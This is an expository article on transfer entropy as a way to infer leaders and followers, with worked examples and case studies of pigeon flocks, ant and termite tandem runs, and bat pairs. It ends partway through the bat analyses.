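# Detecting Leaders and Followers with Transfer Entropy in Animal, Human and Human–AI Groups

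## Leading, following and what transfer entropy measures

Transfer entropy, a statistic from information theory, measures how much the past of one process improves predictions of another's next state, beyond what can be predicted from that other process's own past. The physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) as a general tool for signals that evolve together, such as heart rate and breathing. Researchers have since used it to infer who leads and who follows among fish, birds, bats, insects and people. The same question arises when people work with AI systems.

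A camera or a pair of GPS tags records two animals travelling together. Both turn left, then both turn right, and their tracks look much alike. One animal may be leading the other, each may be responding to the other, or both may simply be following the same hedge. The analyst usually has to work out which from the tracks alone.

### Four senses of leading

Much depends on what "leading" means. Four senses recur in the literature, and in real animals they come apart.

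The simplest way to identify a leader is to see which individual is in front. Strandburg-Peshkin, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018) reviewed methods for identifying leaders in *Inferring influence and leadership in moving animal groups* and judged this one perhaps the most common, because a field worker can note front position by eye. Front position is often a fair guide to influence. In *Disentangling influence over group speed and direction reveals multiple patterns of influence*, Averly, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tracked five meerkat groups by GPS and found that individuals with high influence over the group's movement also tended to spend more time at the front. But a sheepdog works from behind the flock, as Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour*.

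An individual may also lead by moving first, but the first to move is not always the leader. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues recount an observation of an olive baboon troop in which any baboon could start walking, but the troop departed only when one particular old female set off. *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups* (2024) treats refusing to move, which can hold a whole group back, as a route to influence alongside starting a movement that others follow.

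An individual may also lead because it knows something the others do not, such as where the food is. Boos, Pritz and colleagues (2014), in *Leadership in Moving Human Groups*, tested this with a computer game in which people saw only the movements of nearby players and earned money for reaching goals. An informed minority led an uninformed majority to its goal by movement alone. However, movement tracks do not directly show what an individual knows, and Garland and colleagues doubt that anyone can infer this kind of leadership accurately without outside information about the group.

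Most people want to know who changes what others do. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues define influence and leadership in these terms. An individual has influence if its actions change the behaviour of its group-mates, and it leads if it does this repeatedly. They concede that any behaviour a researcher can record is only a proxy for this kind of influence. If A turns before B, A may have caused B to turn, or B may have had its own reasons.

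Garland and colleagues argue that researchers must define the kind of leadership they are studying before they choose a method. Their running example is a herd of migrating caribou. Experienced older animals probably set the long route, while pregnant or nursing females, who need more food, may pull the herd towards better grazing on the way. During the rut, a dominant male herds females and drives off rivals, which gives him influence but doesn't mean he guides the migration. A calf follows its mother, but the same male may ignore her, so which animal leads depends on the follower as well as the period studied. Garland and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the variable they measure (position, speed, heading), the time resolution and lag, and the definition of the group. They also warn that the data can miss signals. A GPS track doesn't record a caribou standing up to announce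 departure, so if the lowest-ranking animals happen to respond first, they will look like the leaders.

Transfer entropy measures something between moving first and changing what others do, which is much of the reason it is hard to interpret. It has no term for motive or knowledge, and it includes position only if the analyst records it.

### Lagged correlation in pigeon flocks

An older and simpler method looks for a delay. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, fitted homing pigeons with 16-gram GPS loggers that took a fix every 0.2 seconds, and recorded 15 flights by flocks of up to ten birds. For each pair of birds, i and j, they computed how well the direction of i at one moment matched the direction of j a little later:

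Cᵢⱼ(τ) = ⟨ vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ) ⟩

Here v is a bird's direction of motion, represented as an arrow of length one, τ is the delay, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. The product inside the brackets is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The analyst tries a range of delays and keeps the one that gives the best match. If j's heading best matches the heading i had 0.4 seconds earlier, i counts as the leader of that pair. If the best delay is negative, j counts as the leader.

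About 63 per cent of the pairs had a clear leader, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds between leader and follower. Nagy and colleagues drew an arrow from leader to follower for each of these pairs, and in 12 of the 15 flights the arrows formed a hierarchy without loops. In these flocks, birds that ranked high overall, and so tended to turn first, also tended to fly near the front (the correlation was 0.863). The study did not settle whether the leaders also knew the way better. In a solo homing test, the higher-ranked birds flew somewhat straighter routes, but the link came close to statistical significance only when the analysis left out one bird that had taken a very long route home.

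Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, applied the method to flocks of two, four and eight birds. The birds' average delays stayed within about a quarter of a second, ahead or behind, at every flock size, but the best-fitting hierarchy weakened as flocks grew.

Pigeon studies also show the method's limits. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) reports that the most frequent delay between two birds was zero, so many pairs had no leader by this standard. Sridhar, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring social influence in animal groups across multiple timescales*, repeated the calculation over windows of 7 to 60 seconds and found that the traits associated with leading depended on the window's length. Over short windows, a pigeon's position relative to its neighbour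 best predicted whether the neighbour followed it, while over 60 seconds, speed and acceleration were slightly better predictors. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues add that the method requires animals that keep moving and assumes that each follower trails its leader by a constant lag.

Two other weaknesses matter more here. Because the method gives each pair a single best delay, it cannot distinguish one-way following from mutual responses in which one bird reacts faster. It also does not test whether the follower's own past would have predicted its turn just as well. For example, two birds flying the same smooth circle match closely at many delays, regardless of which bird is responding to the other.

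### From entropy to transfer entropy

Transfer entropy makes that check part of the measure. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is the sum, over all possible states, of each state's probability multiplied by the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An animal that goes left or right with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit per step. One that goes left nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because the guess "left" is usually correct.

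Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains once an observer knows X:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x)

The drop from H(Y) to H(Y | X) is the mutual information of X and Y. It is symmetric, since X reveals exactly as much about Y as Y does about X, and so it cannot point from a leader to a follower. The usual repair is to shift one series in time. Call the individual whose past does the predicting the source, and the individual whose next state the analyst wants to predict the target. Lagged mutual information is then what the source's state at step n reveals about the target's state one step later:

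M(X→Y) = H(Yₙ₊₁) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | Xₙ)

Schreiber considered adding a time lag to mutual information somewhat ad hoc. Two series with a shared history will each carry information about the other's future, even if no information passes between them. He showed this with a simulated chain of units in which each unit responded only to its neighbour on one side. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a regular alternation. Lagged mutual information was then 1 bit, although the units were exchanging no new information, and transfer entropy was zero. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was indistinguishable from zero at every strength he tried.

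His measure discounts the target's own past before it credits the source with anything:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₙ₊₁ | Yₙ) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | Yₙ, Xₙ)

In words: take the uncertainty about the target's next state given its own present state, and subtract the uncertainty that remains when the source's present state is known as well. Written out as a sum over all combinations of states, the same quantity is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₙ₊₁, yₙ, xₙ) log₂ [ p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ, xₙ) / p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ) ]

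The logarithm for one particular moment is the local transfer entropy, which can be negative even though the average cannot.

The calculation can use more than one past state. Schreiber's general formula uses the last k states of the target and the last l states of the source, where k and l are the history lengths. (*Directed Information* (2026) swaps the letters, using k for the source and l for the target.) An analyst who suspects that a third party is involved can add that party's past to both terms, which gives conditional transfer entropy.

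Because the measure has a separate value for each direction, it can register influence both ways at once. Many studies boil the two values down to net transfer entropy:

T_net(X→Y) = T(X→Y) − T(Y→X)

Researchers commonly treat a positive net transfer entropy from X to Y as evidence that X leads. But subtracting one direction's transfer entropy from the other's discards the size of each, so a net value near zero can come from two animals that ignore each other or from two that respond to each other equally.

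Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a closely related measure that predates transfer entropy by decades. It also measures whether the source's past improves prediction of the target, but it uses linear regression. The analyst predicts the target from its own past, then from its own past plus the source's, and compares the variance of the prediction errors. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that the two measures agree up to a factor of 2 when the variables are jointly normal. Transfer entropy is then half the logarithm of the ratio of the first error variance to the second. If adding the leader's past halves the error variance, the transfer entropy is ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit.

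*Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) explains that two linear regressions fully determine the transfer entropy in such data, so there is little reason to compute anything more elaborate. Computing transfer entropy directly is more useful than linear regression when the response is nonlinear, for instance when a fish reacts to a neighbour's sharp turns but ignores its gentle ones. However, it is harder to calculate and to test for significance. Barnett and colleagues note that statisticians know how the Granger statistic behaves in large samples but have no such general result for transfer entropy.

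### A worked example with two walkers

Suppose two walkers each go left or right at every step. The leader keeps its last direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches. The follower copies the leader's previous direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite. The leader ignores the follower. Over a long walk, each goes left half the time, so each walker's direction has an entropy of 1 bit. The values below use a history length of one step.

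An observer who watches only the follower can predict its next step a little, because the leader tends to keep its direction and the follower tends to copy it. Three links connect one step of the follower to the next: its last step matched the leader's earlier direction (probability 0.9), the leader kept that direction (0.8), and the follower copied it again (0.9). The follower repeats its last step if all three links hold or exactly two fail. This has a probability of 0.692, which leaves 0.89 bits of uncertainty. If the observer also knows the leader's last direction, the only uncertainty left is the follower's one-in-ten chance of copying it wrongly, which is 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.42 bits, is the transfer entropy from leader to follower.

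The leader's next step depends on its own last step and on chance. Knowing the leader's past leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that step, and adding the follower's past doesn't reduce it, so the transfer entropy from follower to leader is exactly zero.

| Measure (bits) | Leader to follower | Follower to leader |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged mutual information | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Transfer entropy | 0.42 | 0 |

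Lagged mutual information gives a higher forward value because it includes 0.11 bits that the follower's own past already supplied. In reverse it gives 0.06 bits, which a researcher could mistake for weak feedback from follower to leader, although there is none. The value is above zero because the follower's present direction copies the leader's earlier one, and since the leader seldom switches, that copy helps a little in predicting the leader's next direction.

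In this simple case, transfer entropy's only advantage is that it is zero from follower to leader. Lagged mutual information is still far larger in the correct direction, and Nagy's method would also identify the right leader, since the best match falls at a delay of one step.

That zero assumes known probabilities, but a researcher with a finite recording has to estimate them. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, observes that the estimates rarely reach zero, even for unrelated series. A value of 0.03 bits therefore means little until the researcher knows what values arise without any interaction. To find out, researchers use surrogate data, which are artificial series that break the real link between the two individuals, for example by pairing one animal's track with a track from another day. Computing transfer entropy on many such series shows how large it gets by chance,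 and only a value clearly above this range counts as evidence that the source helps to predict the target.

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

Even a large and statistically significant transfer entropy shows only that knowing the state of the source helps predict the target. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, distinguish this from causal effect, which is how much the target would change if we changed the state of the source. Measuring causal effect requires an intervention, or enough knowledge of the system to work out what an intervention would do.

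The answers can differ in both directions. If two recorded walkers copy a third, unrecorded one, one after a single step and the other after two, the quicker copier's past predicts the slower one's next move. Transfer entropy from the quicker to the slower is then positive, even though turning the quicker copier around would do nothing to the other. Schreiber found a stronger transfer from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a sleeping patient with apnoea, but he allowed that both could be responding to a common external trigger. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) says more generally that Granger causality and transfer entropy rely completely on the selection of the right variables.

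If the leader in the worked example always goes left, its past never varies, so it cannot improve any prediction, and transfer entropy is zero. Yet if that leader were pushed to the right, the follower would go right nine times in ten. Lizier and Prokopenko found the same gap between transfer entropy and causal effect in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on or off by a fixed rule based on their own state and their neighbours'. Where the row had settled into a repeating pattern, transfer entropy was almost zero, because each cell's own past was enough to predict its next state. Their measure of causal effect stayed high in the same places, because changing a neighbour's state would have changed the cell's next state. Averaged over the whole run, transfer entropy from each cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.08 bits, and causal effect was 0.52 bits.

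The word "transfer" can also mislead readers into thinking that the bits travelled from one individual to the other. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) gives a counterexample. X is a random string of zeros and ones, and Y's next value is 1 if X and Y currently differ and 0 if they agree. Transfer entropy from X to Y is a full bit. But Y's next value can be predicted only from the pasts of X and Y together, and neither past helps on its own, so the bit does not come from X alone. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject it as a measure of flow.

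An animal can change how another moves without leading it. Garland and colleagues describe a simulated group in which each animal follows at most one other, in a simple chain, while all of them swerve to avoid collisions. The swerves are real effects of one animal on another. The researchers say these effects would be enough for transfer entropy to link every animal with every other, so the result would no longer show the chain of leaders.

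Researchers can get closer to learning what would happen if something changed by changing it and watching the result. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues call the difficulty of such experiments a major limitation in the study of leadership, especially in the wild. One successful experiment used feeders that identified songbirds by their microchips and opened only to particular birds. The experimenters could assign the two members of a mated pair to different feeders and see how the pair resolved the conflict.

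## Choosing which behaviour to record: ants and termites

To calculate transfer entropy, a researcher must first turn a recording into a series of states. An animal's track contains its direction, speed, stops and distance from others, and most analyses keep only one or two of these. That choice can determine which animal the analysis identifies as the leader. *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors* (Valentini, Mizumoto and colleagues, 2020) showed this with insects that walk in pairs, one close behind the other.

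### Tandem runs coded in two ways

Biologists call this kind of walk a tandem run. The leader releases a short-range pheromone that attracts the follower, and the follower taps the leader's body with its antennae to signal that it is still there. It is known which animal leads in all three species described here. In the ant *Temnothorax rugatulus*, a leader who already knows the route guides a nestmate, who learns it well enough to repeat the journey alone. In the termites *Coptotermes formosanus* and *Reticulitermes speratus*, a female leads a male while she searches for a place to start a colony. She does not know where she will find one, and neither partner retraces the route.

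Valentini and colleagues filmed 20 ant runs in an arena where barriers formed a corridor with alternating left and right bends. For the termites, they used films of 17 *C. formosanus* pairs and 20 *R. speratus* pairs in a round dish. They took 15 minutes of positions from each run, at 30 frames a second, and coded each track twice, once for turning and once for pausing. They coded turning by whether the path through three successive positions bent clockwise or counterclockwise. They counted the shortest 10 per cent of steps as pauses and the rest as movement. They made surrogate data by pairing leaders with followers from other runs.

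| Transfer entropy (bits) | Leader to follower | Surrogate | Follower to leader | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, turning | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Ant, pausing | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| *C. formosanus*, turning | 0.206 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| *C. formosanus*, pausing | 0.030 | under 0.001 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |
| *R. speratus*, turning | 0.180 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
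| *R. speratus*, pausing | 0.023 | under 0.001 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |

When the ants' tracks were coded as turns, the leader predicted the follower. The 0.037 bits in the other direction are no more than the surrogate data gave, so they are not evidence of influence. When the same tracks were coded as pauses, the follower predicted the leader, and the leader's value was no higher than chance. The test statistics imply that the leader's turns were the better predictor in 19 of the 20 ant runs, and the follower's pauses in all 20. In both termite species, the leader was the better predictor under either coding.

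Transfer entropies in bits are hard to compare between the two codings because their maximum possible values differ. If a tenth of an animal's steps are pauses, its pausing has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for turns split evenly between two directions. Valentini and colleagues also divided each transfer entropy by the uncertainty that remained about the target given its own past. On that scale, the ant leader's turns accounted for about 12 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about the follower's turns, and the follower's pauses accounted for about 8 per cent of the remaining uncertainty about the leader's pauses.

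They also tried a third coding, with three states: pause, clockwise and counterclockwise. In the ants, this coding hid the follower's role, even though it discards less information than the other two. Transfer entropy was 0.266 bits from leader to follower and 0.184 bits from follower to leader, which was no higher than the 0.185 bits from the surrogates for that direction. A researcher who had used only this coding would have concluded that influence ran only from leader to follower.

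Because the pause threshold is a percentile, even an insect that never stopped would have its slowest steps counted as pauses. However, the direction of the result was the same for thresholds anywhere between 5 and 15 per cent. The corridor may also have strengthened the ants' turning result, since the leader reached each bend first and the follower then had to turn there too. Surrogates from different runs would not reproduce that timing, so they would not control for this effect. But the termites had no corridor, and their leaders' turns still predicted their followers' turns.

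### What the ant follower controls

Valentini and colleagues interpret the ants' pauses as acknowledgements, like a listener's "mm-hmm" or the message a computer returns to confirm that data has arrived. The follower breaks contact, the leader stops, and the follower looks around. The leader walks on when the follower touches her again. Under this interpretation, the follower controls how fast she receives information about the route.

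The local transfer entropy results fit this sequence. While the ants were within about two body lengths of each other, the leader's turns provided most of the predictive information. As the gap widened, the follower's behaviour became more informative, predicting first that the leader would pause and later that she would set off again.

But the tracks contain only the position of each insect's body, so they cannot show that a tap was the signal. That interpretation depends on other work. *Robotic communication with ants* (Franks, Podesta and colleagues, 2022) describes the leader in a related species, *Temnothorax albipennis*, as waiting until the follower's antennae touch her. The researchers replaced the leader with a pin that carried pheromone glands, and an operator slowed the pin whenever the follower paused. Ants led this way found their way home significantly more often than ants the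 researchers had carried to the new nest. Followers evidently learn on these runs, but the experiment had no group led without pauses, so it doesn't show how much the pauses contribute to learning.

A comparison of two ant genera also supports the link with learning. *Diacamma* uses tandem runs mainly to move the passive majority of a colony, whereas *Temnothorax* uses them to recruit more recruiters. *Functional and mechanistic diversity in ant tandem communication* (2023) reports that *Diacamma* runs lack the two-way transfer found in *Temnothorax*. One ant following another is therefore not enough to produce two-way transfer.

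The difference between two-way influence in ants and one-way influence in termites is not absolute. Termite followers' pauses predicted their leaders' pauses weakly, but significantly better than the surrogates did. Earlier experiments had also shown that a termite leader, like an ant leader, stops and waits if someone removes the follower. *Prevalence of Same-Sex Sexual Behavior in Termites* reports that the leader also pauses after accidental separations, while the follower keeps searching. Valentini and colleagues' explanation is that termite followers can stop their leaders only at the start of a run and after occasional breaks, whereas ant followers can do so throughout. Transfer entropy averaged over 15 minutes depends on how often an influence operates as well as on whether it exists.

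The ant in front knows the way and sets the direction, but the ant behind strongly influences when they move. The follower also slows the leader down. Basari, Sendova-Franks and colleagues (2025) note in *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments* that a *T. albipennis* leader can travel four times faster without a follower. If leading means repeatedly changing what the other does, both ants lead. The pausing result points away from the known leader, but this is not an error by the method, because the experiment fixed in advance only which ant knew the route, not which one controlled the pace.

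### Choosing the sampling interval and history length

The researcher also has to decide how often to sample the track, because sampling too slowly misses the follower's response. For the two walkers in the earlier example, transfer entropy from leader to follower falls from 0.42 bits to 0.13 if the researcher records only every second step, and to 0.02 at every fourth step, although the walkers' behaviour hasn't changed. In a short recording, 0.02 bits could easily be hard to distinguish from noise.

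Sampling too fast causes different problems. An insect that is walking in one video frame is nearly always walking in the next, so its own past predicts its behaviour well and another insect's past can add little. Small tracking errors also start to look like turns. Basari and colleagues recorded their ants every 0.05 seconds, in which time an ant could move only to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. This produced spurious turning angles, so they kept only one position every 0.4 seconds. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for Granger causality. Detection declines rapidly once the interval is much longer than the process's natural timescale, but sampling too fast also impairs it. Detection is unusually good or poor at particular intervals in between, so a null result at one interval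 is weak evidence that no influence exists.

History length has to be chosen together with the interval, because their product is the time covered. For turning in ants, Valentini and colleagues used nine past states at 1.5-second intervals, or 13.5 seconds of the target's past. For the termites, they used one or two past states, covering between 0.17 seconds and 1 second. In every case, they used only the present state of the source.

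If the target's history is too short, transfer entropy counts information that the target's own past would have supplied as coming from the source. Transfer entropy comes out too low if the source's history is too short, because predictive information is missed, as *Identification of pressure points in modern power systems using transfer entropy* (2025) explains. But long histories need a lot of data. With three possible states and a history of eight steps, there are 6,561 possible histories, and the 20 ant runs supplied only about 14,600 steps for estimating what follows each one. Many histories will have occurred only once or twice, and with so few cases almost any extra variable seems to improve the prediction. This is probably why the surrogates for the three-state coding reached 0.185 bits with no real interaction.

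One way to choose how many of the target's past values to include is to leave out the other animal at first and measure how well the target's own past predicts its next value. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for such calculations, demonstrates this on Schreiber's heart and breathing data. After correction for estimation bias, each series' past gave the most information about its next value when two past values were included, so the analysis uses two.

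*Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017) handles the lag between source and target as a separate step. The researchers first set the histories by minimising the error in predicting each series from its own past. They then varied the lag from 0.02 to 1 second, and the average transfer entropy peaked at 0.12 seconds. In the tandem-run analysis, by contrast, the source always preceded the target by one sampling step, so changing the sampling interval also changed the assumed response time.

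### Picking the settings that give the most transfer

Many researchers skip the separate step and choose the settings that give the highest total transfer entropy, summed over both directions. Valentini, Pavlic and colleagues (2021) did this in *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* and called it common practice. Their total was highest with a history of ten steps and an interval of 0.2 seconds, the shortest their GPS loggers allowed.

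Maximising over the delay makes sense because, if one animal responds to another after a fixed time, the source should be most informative at that delay. This reasoning does not apply to history length, because high transfer entropy may only mean that the target's history is too short, or so long that chance patterns look like influence. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* (2019), a study of tracing faults through industrial plants, found that an automated search for suitable histories and delays made the transfer entropy values significantly smaller.

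Maximising the total can also make the wrong animal look like the leader if the two respond at different speeds. It doesn't favour either animal directly, because the total is the same whichever one is called the source. But suppose A responds strongly to B within half a second, and B responds more weakly to A after three seconds. The total will probably peak near half a second, where B's response is hardly detectable, and B will look like a leader that ignores A. Searching for the best delay in each direction separately avoids this.

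The tandem-run study used a riskier criterion. For each species and coding, Valentini and colleagues tried 900 combinations of interval and history length and kept the one with the largest *net* transfer entropy in either direction. This favours the asymmetry the study set out to measure. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the 900 combinations might amount to only 20 independent tests. Even then, if two insects influenced each other equally, the chance of finding at least one "significant" leader at the 5 per cent level would be 64 per cent. The published significance tests used only the chosen settings, so they did not correct for the search. A fair comparison would repeat the search on every surrogate data set and compare the largest real value with the largest value from each surrogate.

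Here the search probably inflated the sizes more than it affected the directions. Valentini and colleagues mapped net transfer entropy across all 900 combinations and describe the pattern as robust, and nearly all the individual ant runs agree. What is known about the ants' behaviour also supports both directions. The exact timescales are less certain. The best interval for turning in ants, 1.5 seconds, was the longest the researchers tried, so the true peak may lie beyond it. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* advises widening the range when the best value falls at its edge.

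A claim about leadership must therefore specify the behaviour and the timescale. In *T. rugatulus*, the leader's turns predict the follower's about 1.5 seconds ahead, while the follower's pauses predict the leader's about one second ahead. A study of pauses alone would have concluded that the follower leads. The choice of variable also matters in data on bats, and it will matter for people. *Speed, slope, and synchrony*, a study of search-and-rescue teams, measures how well an elected leader's speed predicts each follower's speed, using one-second averages. This measure can help show who sets the team's pace, but not who decides where it searches.

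## Estimating the measure and setting a baseline: bat pairs

After choosing a behaviour, a researcher must estimate the probabilities in the formula from a finite recording. For insects coded as turning clockwise or counterclockwise, the researcher can count how often each combination of states occurs. Estimation is harder for flying bats because the curvature of a bat's path, which measures how tightly it is turning, can take any value, so the same combination of values hardly ever recurs. The recordings are also very short, because a pair of bats crosses the cameras' view in about a second.

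### Bins, kernels and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator sorts the values into bins, such as "nearly straight", "gentle turn" and "sharp turn", and then counts as before. Wide bins hide small changes in turning, while narrow bins leave too few observations in each.

A kernel estimator compares similar moments in the recording instead of sorting values into bins. For each moment, it finds the other moments when each animal was in nearly the same state as it was then. The share of these in which the target's next state was also similar estimates p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ, xₙ). The same share, taken over all moments with a similar target state, whatever the source was doing, estimates p(yₙ₊₁ | yₙ). The analyst chooses how close two values must be to count as similar, but a single cut-off may be too loose for common behaviour and too strict for rare behaviour.

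The KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, fixes the number of neighbours and lets the distance to them vary. With the number set to 8, it widens the search around each moment until it has found the eight most similar moments. The distance is therefore short where data are plentiful and long where they are sparse. Using few neighbours makes the estimates noisy, while using many blurs real differences.

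Two of the three bat studies discussed below used this estimator, through the *JIDT* toolkit. Its estimates are in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Unlike estimates from bins, they can be slightly negative when the true value is near zero.

### Why unrelated series give positive values

If someone tosses a fair coin ten times and estimates its entropy from the result, the estimate equals the true value of 1 bit only if exactly five tosses land heads. Any other count gives a lower estimate, which makes the coin look more predictable than it is. *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method* (2018), a paper on recordings of nerve cells, works through a similar case and finds that the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of observations.

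The shortfall also grows with the number of possible states. *Partial Transfer Entropy on Rank Vectors* (2013) gives it as approximately (B − 1)/(2N) nats for B states and N observations. Transfer entropy combines four entropies, each with its own shortfall:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ) − H(Yₙ) − H(Yₙ₊₁, Yₙ, Xₙ) + H(Yₙ, Xₙ)

If each animal has 8 possible states, these terms cover 64, 8, 512 and 64 combinations. The term with 512 combinations has by far the largest shortfall, and because the formula subtracts that term, transfer entropy comes out too high. Combining the four shortfalls and converting to bits gives the approximate bias for a history length of one:

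bias ≈ (s_X − 1)(s_Y − 1)s_Y / (2N ln 2)

Here s_X and s_Y are the numbers of source and target states. With 1,000 samples and 8 states each, two unrelated animals would show a transfer entropy of about 0.28 bits, two-thirds of the leader-to-follower value in the two-walker example. With 2 states each, the bias is only about 0.0014 bits. The eight-state figure is rough because there are, on average, fewer than two observations for each of the 512 combinations of states.

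An analyst also needs to know how widely chance values scatter around this average. *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) supplied a general result for large samples, which Barnett and colleagues had lacked in 2009. If there is no real transfer, 2N times the estimate in nats follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve with exact tables. *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) uses the same result to build a significance test for discrete series. In the eight-state example, chance values would have a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits, so chance could easily produce an estimate of 0.30 bits but would be unlikely to produce 0.35.

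Longer histories make the bias worse, and Kirkley proposes a "reduced" transfer entropy that adjusts the estimate downwards to help correct for it.

These formulas assume that the chosen history includes all the information the target's own past holds about its next state. A single-step history breaks this assumption when the flight path is smooth, because one curvature value doesn't show whether the bat is tightening its turn or coming out of it. For such data, researchers generally rely on surrogates.

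### Shuffling time or swapping partners

Surrogate data can break the link between two animals in several ways, and each tests a different explanation for a high transfer entropy. The crudest is to shuffle one animal's time steps, which shows what values arise by chance from a sample of that size. But shuffling also turns a smooth flight path into a jagged one that no bat could fly. Two bats that ignore each other may still both turn gradually in the same direction for a while, and a shuffled series will almost never reproduce such a match.

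*Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks* (2026) instead shifts the whole source series by a random amount of time. The series keeps its smoothness but no longer lines up with the target. This baseline accounts for chance matches between smooth tracks, but not for the effects of shared surroundings. If a cave wall makes every bat turn left at the same place, shifting one track separates the two left turns in time, and the real pair will look coupled by comparison.

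To control for the wall, the researcher swaps partners, pairing the front bat from one flight with the rear bat from another, much as the tandem-run study did with ants and termites. Both bats in the false pair flew past the same wall, so the baseline includes any similarity the wall caused.

| Surrogate | What stays the same | Explanation it tests | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
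| Time steps shuffled | How often each value occurs | Chance in a finite sample | Smooth movement, shared surroundings |
| Series shifted in time | Each animal's smooth movement | Accidental matches between smooth tracks | Shared surroundings |
| Partners swapped | Smooth movement and the common route | Similar paths through the same place | Events that affected only one pair |

As with the bends in the ants' corridor, swapping partners controls for surroundings only approximately, because it does not preserve the interval at which real partners reach the same place. It also does not control for events that affect only one real pair, such as a gust of wind or a passing insect that makes both bats turn.

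### Pairs leaving a cave in Shandong

Orange and Abaid (2015), in *A transfer entropy analysis of leader-follower interactions in flying bats*, applied transfer entropy to the curvature of the flight paths of pairs of bats. They binned the data, analysed each pair separately and allowed for a delay in the response. They found a trend suggesting that one bat led the other, apparently the front bat leading the rear, but it was not statistically significant, which they attributed partly to the small number of pairs.

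Roy, Howes and colleagues (2019) returned to the question with more flights in *Extracting Interactions between Flying Bat Pairs Using Model-Free Methods*. They filmed mouse-eared bats leaving a cave in Shandong, China, where about 2,000 roosted. Ten pairs flew without obstacles in 2014, and Orange and Abaid had already analysed pairs from this group. In 2015 the researchers hung thin films across the route to form a maze. Fourteen pairs flew through it and six turned away. The researchers treated the first bat to enter the cameras' view as the front bat.

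Each pair had too little data to analyse alone. The ten pairs without obstacles gave about 130 time steps each, and even with four bins per bat the bias would have been about 0.2 bits. Roy and colleagues therefore joined the curvature series of all the front bats end to end, did the same for the rear bats, and calculated one transfer entropy in each direction for the whole group. They compared both values with those from 100 data sets in which they had swapped partners. They decided against shuffling time steps because the resulting baseline was so close to zero that almost every result would have looked significant.

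| Group | Pairs | Pooled time steps | Transfer entropy above baseline | Cross mapping above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 10 | 1,317 | Rear to front only | Both directions, rear to front stronger |
| Flew through maze | 14 | 3,452 | Both directions | Neither direction |
| Turned away from maze | 6 | 4,745 | Both directions | Front to rear only |
| All pairs | 30 | 9,514 | Both directions | Neither direction |

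Only the pairs without obstacles showed one-way transfer, which Roy and colleagues interpreted as leadership by the rear bat. They suggested that sonar could explain this, since a bat's calls travel forwards and the bat in front may hear them and respond. This would differ from the pattern in pigeons, where leadership tends to come from the front, according to *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons*.

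The evidence comes from only 7.3 seconds of flight for the ten pairs together, or 1,317 steps at 180 steps a second. The median flight across all 30 pairs lasted 1.26 seconds, and the analysis could use only the part when both bats were in view. The cameras recorded 60 frames a second, and Roy and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the positions and resampled it at 180. This tripled the number of steps without adding any observations of the bats, so the 1,317 steps come from about 440 frames. The swapped pairs went through the same process, so resampling alone doesn't explain the difference from the baseline.

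The result also depended on the estimator's neighbour setting. Roy and colleagues tried every setting from 2 to 15 and reported the result for 8. For the pairs without obstacles, rear-to-front transfer was significant only at settings above 5. Low settings are noisy, so the lack of significance there doesn't refute the effect, but a strong effect would probably still have been significant. For all 30 pairs together, transfer in both directions was significant at every setting. When the researchers used three-dimensional velocity instead of curvature, the pairs without obstacles again showed only rear-to-front transfer. This gives the result some support, although both measures come from the same few seconds of flight.

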